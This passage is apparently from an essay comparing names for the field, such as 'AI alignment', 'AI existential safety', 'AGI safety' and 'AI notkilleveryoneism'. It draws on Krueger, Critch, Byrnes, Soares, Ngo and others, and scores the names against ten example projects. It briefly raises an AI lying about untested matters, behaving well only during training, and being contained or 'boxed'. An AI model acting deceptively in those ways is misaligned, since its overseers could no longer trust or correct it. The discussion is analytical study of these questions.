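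He begins with assurance, which means establishing with good evidence that a system is as aligned as its developers claim. He compares machine learning to training a dog with treats, where the trainer sees the tricks but not what the dog wants. Likewise, a developer might ask a chatbot 10,000 questions, find no lies and call it aligned, although it would lie about something nobody tested. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become "more aligned" on several measures as they have become more capable, though it adds that the improvement is too small for the rising stakes. One of these measures is compliance with the spec, the developer's written description of how a model should behave. Such a score records good behaviour without showing what caused it.

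Mixing up alignment and assurance can also have the opposite effect. MIRI argued in 2014 that it was not enough for a system to seem aligned, and that researchers needed a theoretical understanding of why they could be confident in it. Someone who includes this requirement in the definition of "alignment" will say that alignment is unsolved even if a particular AI has excellent goals, because nobody can prove that it does.

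People also talk as if an AI either is aligned or isn't. Krueger points out that no AI has ever been perfectly aligned and that nobody knows how aligned an AI needs to be. An assistant that follows instructions 999 times out of 1,000 but deletes the wrong folder once may be good enough for holiday photos but not for hospital records. Neither "aligned" nor "misaligned" conveys both the failure and the 999 successes. When Christiano called ChatGPT misaligned for inventing facts, a reader could have thought he meant something much more sinister.

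Researchers who call a model "pretty aligned" often mean only intent alignment. Krueger contrasts this with value alignment, which means that the AI acts in accordance with a person's values. Someone who asks an AI to draft an email can read the draft before sending it, but if they let the AI manage all their money and make investments nobody asked for, they depend on its values being close enough to their own. Success at the first task is weak evidence that the AI can be trusted with the second. It is also a mistake to hold a translation app to the standard of value alignment and conclude that it is unsafe because nobody has worked out human values.

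The fourth confusion is the assumption that current methods will work on superintelligence. RLHF relies on people to judge answers, and they can check the capital of Peru but not a chip design that no engineer understands. A clever AI might also behave well only during training. Krueger adds that companies plan to have AI build smarter AI, so superintelligence could work quite differently from current systems. This confusion makes AI look safer than it is, unless current methods do turn out to scale. Krueger claims only that they may break down.

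Finally, people equate solving alignment with preventing a catastrophe. An aligned AI could still faithfully serve a company that cares only about profit, or help a general overthrow an elected government. In a paper on gradual disempowerment, Krueger and his co-authors argue that AIs might end up aligned with institutions that don't fundamentally care about people. Anyone who overlooks such cases will be too optimistic. They may also assume that a failure of alignment guarantees disaster, and forget that people could monitor the AI, switch it off or decide not to build it.

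### "Alignment" at conferences

Academic conferences now use "alignment" for almost everything in this section, including things that the narrow definitions exclude. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has given alignment its own track at its large annual conference. The *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* for the 2026 conference asks for papers on ensuring that the goals and actions of AI systems "are aligned with human values". The full list of topics, which the Language Log post *Alignment* reproduces, includes governance, protection against malicious users, the control of superintelligence, and ways for the people affected by AI to help choose its values.

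This track includes governance and protection against misuse, which fall outside Christiano's definition, so it covers much of what other people call AI safety. Its name may have replaced one that included "safe", since the 2025 call still refers in one place to "SRRAI", apparently left over from an earlier track on "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI". Despite the track's breadth, AAAI told reviewers that year to ask whether a paper's method helped with "the objective of AI Alignment", which implies a single objective. For 2027, AAAI added that the track's questions arise in systems already in wide use as well as in the most capable ones.

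Other academics use "alignment" for a training method. In April 2026, INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, hosted a talk by the statistician Weijie Su on a systematic bias that RLHF introduces. The announcement describes language models as "aligned with human preferences" through RLHF. *CALMA*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), explains alignment in passing as "enforcing values" on qualities such as helpfulness and toxicity. It criticizes developers for often choosing these values themselves from unrepresentative and largely Western samples, which is a problem of goalcraft within work on training data.

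Fairness researchers have taken up the word too. Dieng (2026), in *[CFP] ICLR 2026 AFAA Workshop*, invited papers on algorithmic fairness "across alignment procedures", treating alignment as a process whose fairness researchers could check. ICML's Pluralistic Alignment Workshop (2026) invited policy papers alongside technical work. By contrast, the 2027 call for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) lists safety with fairness and privacy under "societal considerations".

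"Alignment" also has academic meanings that have nothing to do with an AI's goals. A 2026 ICLR workshop on representational alignment welcomed research on how artificial and biological systems represent information, and used "alignment" for the relation between those representations. A network could process pictures much as a human brain does and still pursue a terrible goal. The word was common in scholarship long before either use spread. Biologists, for example, align DNA sequences to see where they match. The Language Log post reports 19,000 results containing "alignment" in Google's research index for 1970–74 and 1.22 million for 2010–14. Part of that growth comes from the index itself, but "alignment" also rose relative to the word "results", from about a tenth as common to 1.6 times as common, before falling to about half as common by 2020–24.

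## "AI existential safety" and other names that state the danger

Neither "AI safety" nor "AI alignment" mentions extinction, and some people who want to prevent it have looked for a name that does. "AI existential safety" has been the most successful. *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who called the variant "AGI existential safety" the most popular term that is relatively unambiguous.

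*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, examines how each of 29 directions in AI research might help humanity avoid extinction. Critch, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, explained the choice of "existential safety" in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He said people had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing extinction. He wasn't sure this had been a mistake, because computer scientists had found it hard to discuss bad outcomes of any kind. But by 2020 he had often heard people say that navigation for self-driving cars was "not really AI safety", which made no sense to anyone who took the words literally.

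### Extinction and nothing else

Critch and Krueger use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction. The usual definition, which comes largely from Nick Bostrom, also covers outcomes such as a totalitarian government that lasts forever. Critch preferred the narrower meaning because computer scientists are "allergic" to vague concepts, and it is fairly easy to say whether any humans are left. He also didn't want people who work against permanent tyranny to quarrel over whether it is worse than extinction. He called such dangers "societal-scale risks".

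The narrower meaning still has unclear cases. If everyone replaced themselves with a digital copy of their mind, people could disagree about whether humanity was extinct. Critch and Krueger left this open because they doubted the answer would affect current research much. A more practical problem is that many readers already know Bostrom's definition and will assume that "existential safety" covers permanent tyranny too.

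Critch and Krueger describe existential safety as more than ordinary safety on a larger scale. Critch thinks of ordinary safety as preventing acute harm, such as a car hitting someone at a particular place and time. But humanity could die out over many years from the combined effects of many AI systems, even if none of them did anything as sudden as a crash. Rules that stop many parties from harming one another are usually called ethics, so Critch expected work on AI ethics to contribute to existential safety too. Critch and Krueger also warned that a safety method might work on the systems of 2020 but fail on stronger ones, giving people false confidence in the meantime.

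### Why they did not call it alignment

Critch and Krueger organised their agenda around "delegation", in which people hand a task to AI systems. They regarded alignment as the simplest case, with one person and one system. The meaning of "aligned" is fairly clear for an assistant with only one user, but much less clear for a thousand assistants with a thousand users who want different things.

Critch's example is pollution. Each driver gets to work on time but adds a little pollution, and together drivers make the air dirty even though none of them wants that. Similarly, AI systems could each do what their owners want and together destroy the conditions that people need to live. Critch and Krueger also cite the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, which they attribute to the trading algorithms of competing firms.

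Critch expected companies to solve the simple case without much encouragement, because customers pay for AI that does what they want. The later history of chatbots partly supports him, since training models to follow instructions turned them into products. But a company can sell a well-behaved assistant without knowing how it would act if nobody could switch it off, so customer demand may solve less of the problem than he expected. He thought cooperation between systems with different owners would be neglected, because no single company would be responsible for it.

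The agenda also avoids "AGI" and "superintelligence". Its central term is "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop even if they all agreed to. Such a system need not be generally more intelligent than people. A virus, for example, can kill a far more intelligent animal by copying itself too fast for the immune system. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment.

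One reader described the effect of these distinctions in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*. The reader had assumed, without examining the idea, that solving alignment would prevent extinction, and the separate terms made the reader notice this assumption. The reader already cared about the subject, so this is evidence that the vocabulary can help insiders think, but it doesn't tell us much about how outsiders would respond to it.

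### Krueger's note of 2023

In a short 2023 note on the Alignment Forum, Krueger complained that people there still used "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" interchangeably. He wanted to reserve "alignment" for getting AI to try to do what people want. If the term meant getting AI to actually do what people want, he wrote, others could reply that most AI research has that goal. Using it for all work to prevent extinction would suggest that alignment was the only way to prevent it.

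Krueger gave four reasons for keeping the two apart. One is that a moderate gain in alignment might mainly increase the demand for AI. Suppose an AI office assistant used to ignore one instruction in ten and now ignores one in a hundred. It is still unreliable, but many more firms will buy it and let it handle their payments. He thought the case for alignment was much weaker for small improvements like this than for complete success. He did not estimate how demand would respond, so his claim about demand remains a conjecture.

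Even perfectly obedient AI would not guarantee survival. Krueger suggested that if everyone woke up a million times smarter, the world might end by noon. Obedient AI could have a similar effect by giving every user enormous power, including users who want a war.

Krueger's other two reasons do not depend on a forecast. Governments could agree not to build a dangerous system, which would reduce the risk without improving any AI's goals. Assurance also helps, because a developer who finds out that a model has bad goals can decide not to release it. These two points show that alignment and existential safety are different, even if he is wrong about demand.

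Most of the replies were about terminology. One participant opposed narrowing the meaning of "alignment" on the Alignment Forum website, since people had used the word broadly from early on, but was willing to say "AI x-safety" where confusion was likely. The participant also pointed out that "existential" is problematic because existential risks include futures in which humanity survives.

Another participant warned that people easily shorten "AI existential safety" to "AI safety", which they take to mean self-driving cars. A third thought this association was out of date, because researchers at the leading laboratories rarely worked on self-driving cars any more. This participant argued that no term can be mainstream and still reliably refer to catastrophe until the idea of catastrophe is itself mainstream. Even "catastrophic risk" might come to include accidents that kill dozens of people.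 The meaning of "existential risk" seemed less likely to broaden in this way, but it still could.

Krueger argued that researchers should say what technical work they do and use "existential safety" for the problem that motivates them and for the community that works on it. He didn't think anyone could yet say exactly which technical research counts as existential safety. This is sensible, but it makes the name less useful in a call for papers, where the organisers have to decide what to accept.

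The worry that the name would be shortened was also reasonable. That December, in a talk titled *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) argued that companies have too little incentive to invest in safety because it benefits everyone. He had to add that he meant existential safety, since the word "existential" was not in the title.

### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined a much blunter name, "AI notkilleveryoneism", so that nobody could co-opt it, according to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an outsider's critique of the movement. Someone who studies biased loan decisions can reasonably claim to work on safety, but would be unlikely to say they are stopping AI from killing everyone. A LessWrong commenter quoted Yudkowsky as saying that "AI safety" now meant "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing".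 Another commenter replied that people usually call those topics AI ethics.

Dario Amodei and his co-authors, several of whom were worried about advanced AI themselves, helped to broaden the term "AI safety", and people inside the field never agreed on a definition of "AI alignment". The critique is therefore too simple in describing a movement that lost "AI safety" to outsiders, moved to "AI alignment" and lost that as well.

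A few people did use the new word. In March 2023, a post on MIRI's website discussed a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)" problem, with the older term in brackets, evidently in case readers needed it. The blog post *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (2023), published in May, welcomed people talking more openly about the danger, but still found it "weird" to say that the stakes were higher than merely killing all humans. In the discussion of Krueger's note, one participant would have liked to give the Alignment Forum a similar name, if anyone could find a version that was easy to say.

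The word was never likely to spread far, because it is clumsy and sounds like a joke, which makes it hard to put on a grant application. It is also too specific for some of the people it was meant to describe. One LessWrong commenter advised people not to say "notkilleverybodyism" or "kill literally everyone" unless they were confident that misaligned AI would do exactly that. Someone who expects AI to take power permanently but leave most people alive shares much of Yudkowsky's concern, but the name doesn't cover that outcome.

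Critics of the movement were unhappy for a different reason. *Some reasons to not say Doomer* argued against the word "doomer", though not confidently enough to tell everyone to stop using it. The post suggested "AI pessimist" for those who think a bad outcome quite likely, and "AI concerned" for those who think the outcome could be bad enough to worry about. It preferred longer descriptions where possible, arguing that they discourage talk about people and leave more room for talk about ideas.

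One critic replied that this left outsiders with no good option, because members of the movement told them that "AI safety" now belonged to other people and that "doomers" was rude. The critic chose "doomers", preferring to be rude rather than inaccurate, and promised to switch as soon as the movement agreed on a name and used it.

The complaint is fair, because others will need a word for a movement that, as the critic put it, spends tens of millions of dollars a year on advocacy. The critic didn't mention "AI existential safety", though the term was already available. It may not have solved the problem, because it names a kind of work and offers no short noun for the people who do it.

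### Naming the kind of failure

Other proposals describe how things would go wrong. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum from around 2017 recommended "AI accidents" in place of "AI risk". It observed that people concerned about superintelligence often said "AI risk" when they meant only the risk of a catastrophic accident. Someone who doubted that risk but worried about racist sentencing software then seemed to be denying that AI had any risks.

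"AI accidents" would put both concerns on one scale. A robot that cooks the cat when told to "cook something for dinner" would be near the bottom, and a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would be at the top. The sceptic would only have to say how far up the scale accidents could plausibly go. The author also thought newcomers would see from the word that the danger requires no malice, and that civil servants could discuss very large accidents without risking ridicule by mentioning superintelligence. The author added that engineers talk about car accidents, not "car risk".

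A public policy student liked the term "AI accidents", having received funny looks for mentioning AI risks. Another reader suspected that AI researchers would agree to prevent accidents while thinking of cars, so the speaker would win their agreement by hiding what they were agreeing to. A third remembered chemists relabelling their work as nanotechnology when there was money in it, and feared that researchers would do the same with "AI accidents".

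The best objection to "AI accident" was that an accident sounds like a departure from a system's normal operation, while a superintelligence could do its damage by following its specification exactly. The author's definition of an accident includes bad design, so the term technically covers this case, but listeners will not hear the definition. The word also doesn't convey scale. Jaan Tallinn said in 2012 that in pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. The comparison makes that remark alarming, and "AI accident" would not have been alarming without it.

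Karl von Wendt preferred "uncontrollable AI" to "misaligned AGI". His term is clearer about what people stand to lose, and listeners don't need to know what alignment is or have a view on when AI becomes general. Critch and Krueger's "prepotent" is similar in this respect, but "uncontrollable" is an ordinary word. It conveys less about scale than "prepotent" does, since a computer worm that nobody can eradicate is also uncontrollable, and it leaves out catastrophes caused by people whose AI obeys them perfectly. "Uncontrollable AI" would also be an odd title for a professorship because it names the thing to be avoided.

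### Clarity and standing

Critch suggested imagining how someone who thinks existential risk is ridiculous would read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Such a reader can get through it happily, because it can pass as a paper about robots and vases. Critch and Krueger, by contrast, wrote about extinction throughout their own agenda, and Critch accepted that it would "not go down easy" with anyone unwilling to think about the subject. To keep other readers, they made no claim about how likely extinction was.

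In 2020 he thought the drawback was shrinking. His rough impression was that at least 30% of the researchers he might meet at a large machine learning conference would acknowledge some danger of extinction, compared with almost none six years earlier. Others asked how anyone could worry when robots couldn't fold laundry. He admitted that his impression came from people polite enough to discuss the subject with him.

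The Future of Life Institute now offers fellowships in "AI existential safety", although its 2015 open letter did not mention extinction. Unlike the letter, a fellowship has to attract applicants who share its aim, and it loses little if sceptics stay away. But having the phrase on their CVs may hurt fellows when they apply to departments that think less of it.

Krueger has stressed for years that he works on existential safety, and he still became a professor and a research director at the British government's institute. But this is only one career, and people whom the label harmed would be harder to find. The label would have been too narrow for the institute itself, which also planned to test models for biased outputs.

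## "AGI safety": whether it describes the field more precisely

"AGI safety" names the kind of machine that might cause a disaster, while "AI existential safety" names the disaster itself. A speaker can therefore use "AGI safety" to distinguish the field from work on car crashes and unfair loan decisions without mentioning extinction. In 2022, harfe suggested the term to Hobbhahn, but Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies how to make AGI safe if it works like a human brain, had already been advocating it persistently.

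### Byrnes's three reasons

In *Branding*, a short post on LessWrong, Byrnes explained why he preferred "AGI safety" to "AI alignment". He had noticed that engineers, politicians and military leaders perk up when they hear the word "safety". People across society are familiar with safety engineering, which he described as making sure that systems robustly do what people want. Someone who hears "AI alignment" for the first time doesn't know what it means.

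Byrnes also wanted a name that covers work that isn't strictly alignment. Some researchers study boxing, which means keeping an AI on a computer with no connection to the outside world. Others try to design AIs that do one limited task, look only at the immediate results of their actions, or avoid large effects on their surroundings. Some forecast when AGI will arrive. Byrnes proposed "AGI safety" for all of this and wanted to keep "AI alignment" for value alignment.

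His last reason was that even "value alignment" might be the wrong name, because it suggests that an AI should hold the same values as people. If people value love, an AGI should help them fall in love, not fall in love itself. Byrnes thought "value indirection" came closer to what several well-known proposals involve. In programming, indirection means storing the location of data instead of the data itself. Similarly, a shopping assistant can have the goal of buying whatever Anna wants without sharing her tastes.

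None of these reasons favours "AGI" over "AI". The popularity of "safety" and the need for a broad term would support "AI safety" just as well, and the point about love is an objection to "value alignment". Byrnes later gave a reason to prefer "AGI" in a reply to Soares.

One reader of his post disputed the claim about military leaders. The reader's friend, who worked in AI, had visited Washington and reported that military leaders distinctly disliked the word "safety". Somebody suggested that this was because they want weapons, which make people unsafe, and that they might prefer "alignment" because it could mean "safe for everyone except our targets". Another participant doubted that people with so much responsibility think like that. A more charitable explanation was that "gun safety" can mean teaching people to handle guns or wanting to ban them, and that military leaders support the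 teaching but distrust calls for a ban. The participant who gave this explanation suggested saying "control" to such an audience.

Byrnes replied that he had been thinking of DARPA, the American military's research agency, which has programmes called Safe Documents, Safe Genes and Safe Autonomy. He granted that DARPA might not be representative. The evidence on each side is thin: one friend's report and a few programme names. Both could be accurate, since the managers who name DARPA's programmes are not the leaders the friend met.

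### Soares's objection to "safety"

Soares's complaint that "safety" suggests a harmless but useless system applies equally to "AGI safety" and "AI safety". In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, he pointed out that people can already build AIs that won't destroy the world. He thinks the hard part is building one that is both safe and powerful enough to end the period in which somebody else could build a dangerous AGI. He also associated the word with people who refuse any risk, however large the benefits. Ordinary engineers accept some risk in exchange for other benefits, for example by designing cars that go faster than walking pace.

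Soares's own standard for a safe AGI is very different from the everyday meaning of "safe". Following Yudkowsky, he counts an AGI as safe if the probability that its release kills over a billion people is 50% or less. He chose such a low bar because he expects almost all of the difficulty to lie in moving away from near-certain extinction. He compared this to a randomised circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. Running the circuit 10,000 times and taking the majority answer gives the right result about 98% of the time, as long as the errors are independent. The comparison is loose, because nobody can take a majority vote among 10,000 launches of an AGI, but Soares's point was that a team able to reduce the risk to 50% would probably understand the problem well enough to reduce it much further.

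Few people outside the field would call such a machine safe. One reader asked whether Soares would be happy to release an AI with a 25% chance of killing over a billion people, and said that nothing in the post showed that AI researchers weren't "Stalin on steroids". Others explained that Soares was describing a milestone on the way to a much lower risk. The misunderstanding is still a problem for the term "AGI safety", because any researcher who used Soares's standard would have to give the same explanation.

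Some replies defended the word "safety". One participant thought that "safe AI" promises no risk at all, but that "AI safety", like "aircraft safety", accepts some. The comparison also helps answer the worry about useless systems, since aircraft safety doesn't mean preventing crashes by keeping every aircraft on the ground. Another participant described safety as an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring and careful deployment as well as alignment. On that view, Soares was wrong to treat safety as a property that a single machine either has or lacks.

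Byrnes almost certainly wrote the reply that called "AGI safety" "plausibly the least bad option". It repeats his arguments from *Branding* and recommends "Safety ≠ alignment (but they're close!)", a chapter of his series on brain-like AGI.

In this reply, Byrnes argued for saying "AGI" rather than "AI". He said people had begun to use "AI alignment" for getting very weak AIs to do what their users want, whereas "AGI" implies a certain level of power. A company that had built a harmless but feeble program therefore couldn't claim to have solved AGI safety. Soares had also complained that safety is only part of the goal. In response, Byrnes called the larger project "safe and beneficial AGI" and kept "AGI safety" for the part that tries to make AGIs that don't kill everyone.

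Byrnes admitted that his defence would fail if people started to call weak systems AGI, though he hadn't seen much of this by 2022. He also considered the objection that AI might transform the world without any AGI, for example if thousands of specialised programs, each able to do only one job, together did most of the world's work. "AGI safety" seems to exclude that case. Byrnes counted this as an advantage, because he didn't expect it to happen and wasn't working on it. The name is therefore precise for him partly because of his forecast, and it would describe the work badly for anyone who expects the specialised programs.

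### How Richard Ngo's report got its name

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo published a long report, as a series of posts, on why AGI might endanger humanity. He first called it "AI safety from first principles", and its web address still contains those words. A reader objected to the title, citing Critch's argument that "AI safety" was too broad. The reader suggested "AI existential safety", "AI as an extinction risk" or "AI alignment" instead, and thought the last was the most accurate name for the field. The reader also passed on a colleague's observation that no field has a three-word name, though natural language processing does.

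Ngo found the objection reasonable but wasn't fond of the alternatives, and asked what the reader thought of "AGI safety". The reader considered it a definite improvement because it was more specific, but thought it still didn't convey scale. An AGI could also fail in medium-sized ways, and the report was about threats on the scale of extinction. The reader suggested three more titles, including "AGI Extinction From First Principles".

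Ngo agreed that this was a problem but not a big one. "Who's talking about medium-size risks from AGI?" he asked. He wanted readers to assume AGI would be so important that any discussion of its safety would be about humanity's survival. He also thought that putting "extinction" in the title would use up "weirdness points", meaning some of the limited patience people have for strange ideas. He said even people in the field seldom used the word.

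Somebody replied that they had written about medium-sized risks from AGI. They quoted their own definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at 10 million deaths, or about one person in 800. They had also described an AI that attacks civilisation and is destroyed along with much of humanity. This reply answered Ngo's rhetorical question, though one example doesn't show that many readers would think of such cases. A year later, during LessWrong's review of posts from 2020, a participant suggested "AI Catastrophe from First Principles", but the title remained *AGI safety from first principles*.

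Ngo's choice of "AGI safety" was a compromise between accuracy and respectability. "AGI" excluded self-driving cars, and leaving out "extinction" avoided putting people off. Readers have to work out the scale of the danger for themselves, which is fairly harmless in the title of a report, because anyone who opens it will soon find out, but riskier in a job title or course name, which many people will see without reading further.

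### A course that dropped "AGI" and brought it back

Ngo also designed the curriculum for an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, which invited applications for early 2022, reports that the previous round had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. The organisers later set up a nonprofit, BlueDot Impact, to run the course. According to *Announcing BlueDot Impact*, the public mostly knew the organisation by the names of its courses, so a change to the course's name mattered more than a change to a subtitle would have.

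The organisers advertised their early 2023 course as "AGI Safety Fundamentals: Alignment Course". By June they had renamed the website "AI Safety Fundamentals". In a note to applicants for the next course, they announced the change without giving a reason and promised an explanation within a week. They may have wanted to avoid a word that sounds speculative to newcomers, or to make room for a wider range of subjects, but the change alone is poor evidence for either motive.

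The organisation later closed the separate website as well. BlueDot Impact's *Course website consolidation* gives two reasons, neither related to "AGI": many students took courses in both AI safety and biosecurity, and one site was easier to maintain than several.

The term "AGI" has since returned. In 2026, BlueDot Impact recommends starting with its course "AGI Strategy", and offers "Technical AI Safety" to people who already know how language models work. The outline of *AGI Strategy* includes the concentration of power, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure, so the course covers much more than a single machine that escapes control. On its page for *Frontier AI Governance*, BlueDot answers a question about whether the course is about corporate governance or AI ethics by saying that its focus is "frontier AI and AGI". BlueDot therefore uses "AGI" to prevent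 much the same misunderstanding that Hobbhahn encountered in his conversations with academics.

Google DeepMind also uses the term, but without Byrnes's distinction between "AGI safety" and "alignment". In February 2025, Vika and Shah announced *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* (2025), which consists of 75 minutes of talks and exercises. They described it as an introduction to AI alignment, but it also covers the company's approach to governance, which Byrnes would have included in "AGI safety" but not in "alignment". DeepMind appears to use the two names almost interchangeably, at least when its alignment team presents its work to students.

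### What "AGI" means, and who distrusts it

"AGI safety" can't be more precise than "AGI", which people define differently. Rob Bensinger of MIRI once defined AGI, in a discussion about the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, as AI that can reason about the messy physical world in the general way that let people reach the Moon and build particle accelerators. OpenAI described AGI in 2023 as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A machine that reasoned exactly as well as a good human engineer would probably meet Bensinger's definition but not OpenAI's.

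Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he regretted that the company had "doubled down" on the term "AGI". He found it confusing because it emphasises generality above everything else. He said GPT-3 was general, but the company didn't feel comfortable calling it AGI because it also wanted human-level competence.

The lack of an agreed definition of AGI may not matter much when naming a field. Biologists don't agree on a definition of life, but few people are confused about what biology is. Researchers who disagree about borderline cases can still agree that a machine able to run a company and design its own successor would be an AGI, and that preventing it from harming people would be AGI safety. A law that applied only to AGI would need a much sharper definition, because a company could otherwise avoid the law by arguing that its model fell just short of AGI.

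Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, has a more serious objection. He dislikes "AGI" mostly because it sounds distinct and specific, although he doesn't really know what it means. He is also wary of language that suggests AI will suddenly become capable of catastrophe at some threshold, and he prefers phrases such as "risks from increasingly advanced AI systems". Someone who has learned to worry about AGI might relax on hearing that a new model isn't AGI.

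Some academics object to the goal of building AGI as well as to the word. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues that the term gives a false impression of agreement, and that researchers should say which specific goals they are pursuing and for whose benefit. People who work on AI ethics have also dismissed "AGI" as marketing hype from the companies trying to build it. A researcher with this view may refuse to attend a workshop on AGI safety because the title seems to imply that the companies' account of their work is correct.

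The best-known survey on the subject is weaker evidence about the name. AAAI's *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* reported the views of 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A similar share prioritized AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. These opinions are about methods and priorities, so a respondent could doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still find "AGI safety" a clear name for the work. The survey suggests that many academics would think the work premature, and they might think the same of work called "AI existential safety".

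### Catastrophes without AGI

Critch and Krueger's example of a virus that kills a more intelligent animal shows why generality may not be necessary for a catastrophe. A program that could only design viruses would fail every test of general intelligence, but someone could still use it to start a pandemic. In the discussion about the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, an editor worried that "AGI" implies that AI must be general to have the effects people fear, and would have preferred an adjective that described what AI could do to the world. Bensinger agreed that the page could discuss the problem, but still liked "AGI" because people recognised it.

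"Transformative" is such an adjective. Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI". It wanted a name that covered many ways of helping during the transition, and liked "saying what you're for, not what you're against".

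The new name, "transformative AI", has problems too. Some people use it for a particular machine and others for a general state of the world. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined it more precisely as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. That is easier to measure, but it draws attention away from effects that have little to do with growth, such as extinction. "Transformative AI safety" would also be long and awkward to say.

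"Frontier AI", the term the British government chose for its 2023 summit, refers to the most advanced models at any given time. It avoids the argument about whether a model is general enough, since people can usually agree on which models are the newest and strongest. But it stops covering a dangerous model as soon as better ones appear. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 and isn't now, although its abilities haven't changed.

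### Ten projects as a test

The table shows which of ten example projects each of the four main names would cover. All ten prevent some harm from AI, so they all belong to AI safety in the broad sense. The column headed "narrow sense" shows which projects aim to prevent extinction or a permanent loss of control. The other columns follow the literal meaning of each name. The chatbots are current ones that fall short of AGI. The deception, containment, values, treaty and assurance projects all concern systems powerful enough to count as AGI.

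| Project | Narrow sense | AI safety | AI alignment | AGI safety | AI existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for cars | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Removing bias from hiring software | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Getting an office chatbot to follow instructions | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Blocking chatbots' help with bioweapons | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Detecting deception by an AI | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
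| Containing a capable agent | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Teaching an AI human values | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Treaties on AI training | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Preventing a gradual loss of human influence | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Assurance for advanced systems | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

A name can go wrong by including a project that doesn't belong or by missing one that does. Counting both kinds of error gives these totals:

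| Name | Narrow sense: wrongly includes | Narrow sense: misses | Broad sense: wrongly includes | Broad sense: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI alignment | 1 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| AGI safety | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| AI existential safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

"AI existential safety" is the best name for the narrow sense, and "AI safety" is the best for the broad one. Their scores are perfect partly because each name means almost the same as the sense it fits, so the results for the other two names are more informative. "AGI safety" has two errors for the narrow sense, only one fewer than "AI safety", and it never wrongly includes a project. "AI alignment" ranks last for both senses because most of the projects don't change what an AI is trying to do.

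Several of the classifications are debatable. Many researchers would count assurance and deception detection as alignment research, though Krueger separates finding out whether an AI is aligned from making it aligned. Blocking help with bioweapons could also count as alignment if a company trains the chatbot to refuse, but not if a separate filter deletes the answer. If all three projects counted, "AI alignment" would have four errors under the narrow sense and still come last. It would leave out five projects under the broad sense and tie with "AGI safety".

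What "AGI safety" covers depends on what counts as AGI. If current chatbots count, the term correctly includes the bioweapons project but wrongly includes the office chatbot, so it still misclassifies two cases under the narrow sense. The gradual loss of influence is also hard to classify. The table is based on the assumption that many specialised systems cause it, none of them an AGI. But an AGI could speed up the process, and BlueDot teaches the subject in a course with "AGI" in its title.

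It is also uncertain which projects belong to the narrow sense. A pandemic might kill hundreds of millions of people without threatening humanity's survival. The bioweapons project would then fall outside the narrow sense, and "AGI safety" would make only one error. A researcher might argue that the office chatbot project belongs, because following instructions is an early step towards controlling much stronger systems. If so, "AGI safety" would leave out three projects while "AI safety" would wrongly include only two, making "AI safety" the better name. "AI existential safety" would still be better than both, since it would then cover the chatbot too.

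The totals also depend on the choice of projects. If the field is defined narrowly, software that reads X-rays and a filter for fraudulent emails would each add an error for "AI safety" and none for "AGI safety". The advantage of "AGI safety" therefore grows with the amount of everyday work that people are likely to confuse with the field.

The literal meaning of "AI safety" may also be the wrong one to judge the term by. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish how people would define a term from how they apply it. They argue that AI safety researchers may accept the broad definition but often talk and act as if the field were narrower. If listeners also leave out cars and hiring software when they hear "AI safety", the term misclassifies only the office chatbot under the narrow sense, and so does better than "AGI safety". But the academics whom Hobbhahn met thought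 of cars first.

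## Other claims on the word "safety": ethics, engineering and government

Some researchers think that academics who hear "AI safety" and think of cars have understood the term correctly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should define the term broadly, counting a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

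They recommend a change in how insiders use the term. Their method, conceptual engineering, is to ask what people need a concept for and then choose the concept that best serves those purposes. The fact that insiders currently use the term differently is therefore a weak objection to their view.

### The argument for the broad sense

Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The best concept of AI safety is the one that does two jobs best. It should explain why the research that everyone counts as AI safety belongs in one field, and it should help to reduce harm from AI.
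2. The broad concept does the explaining well. A philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents tend to seek power has little in common with an engineer who writes software to detect unusual inputs, except that both want to prevent harm from AI.
3. A narrower concept explains less, because it leaves out research that clearly belongs. A wider one would let in projects that don't aim to prevent harm, and the collection would have nothing in common.
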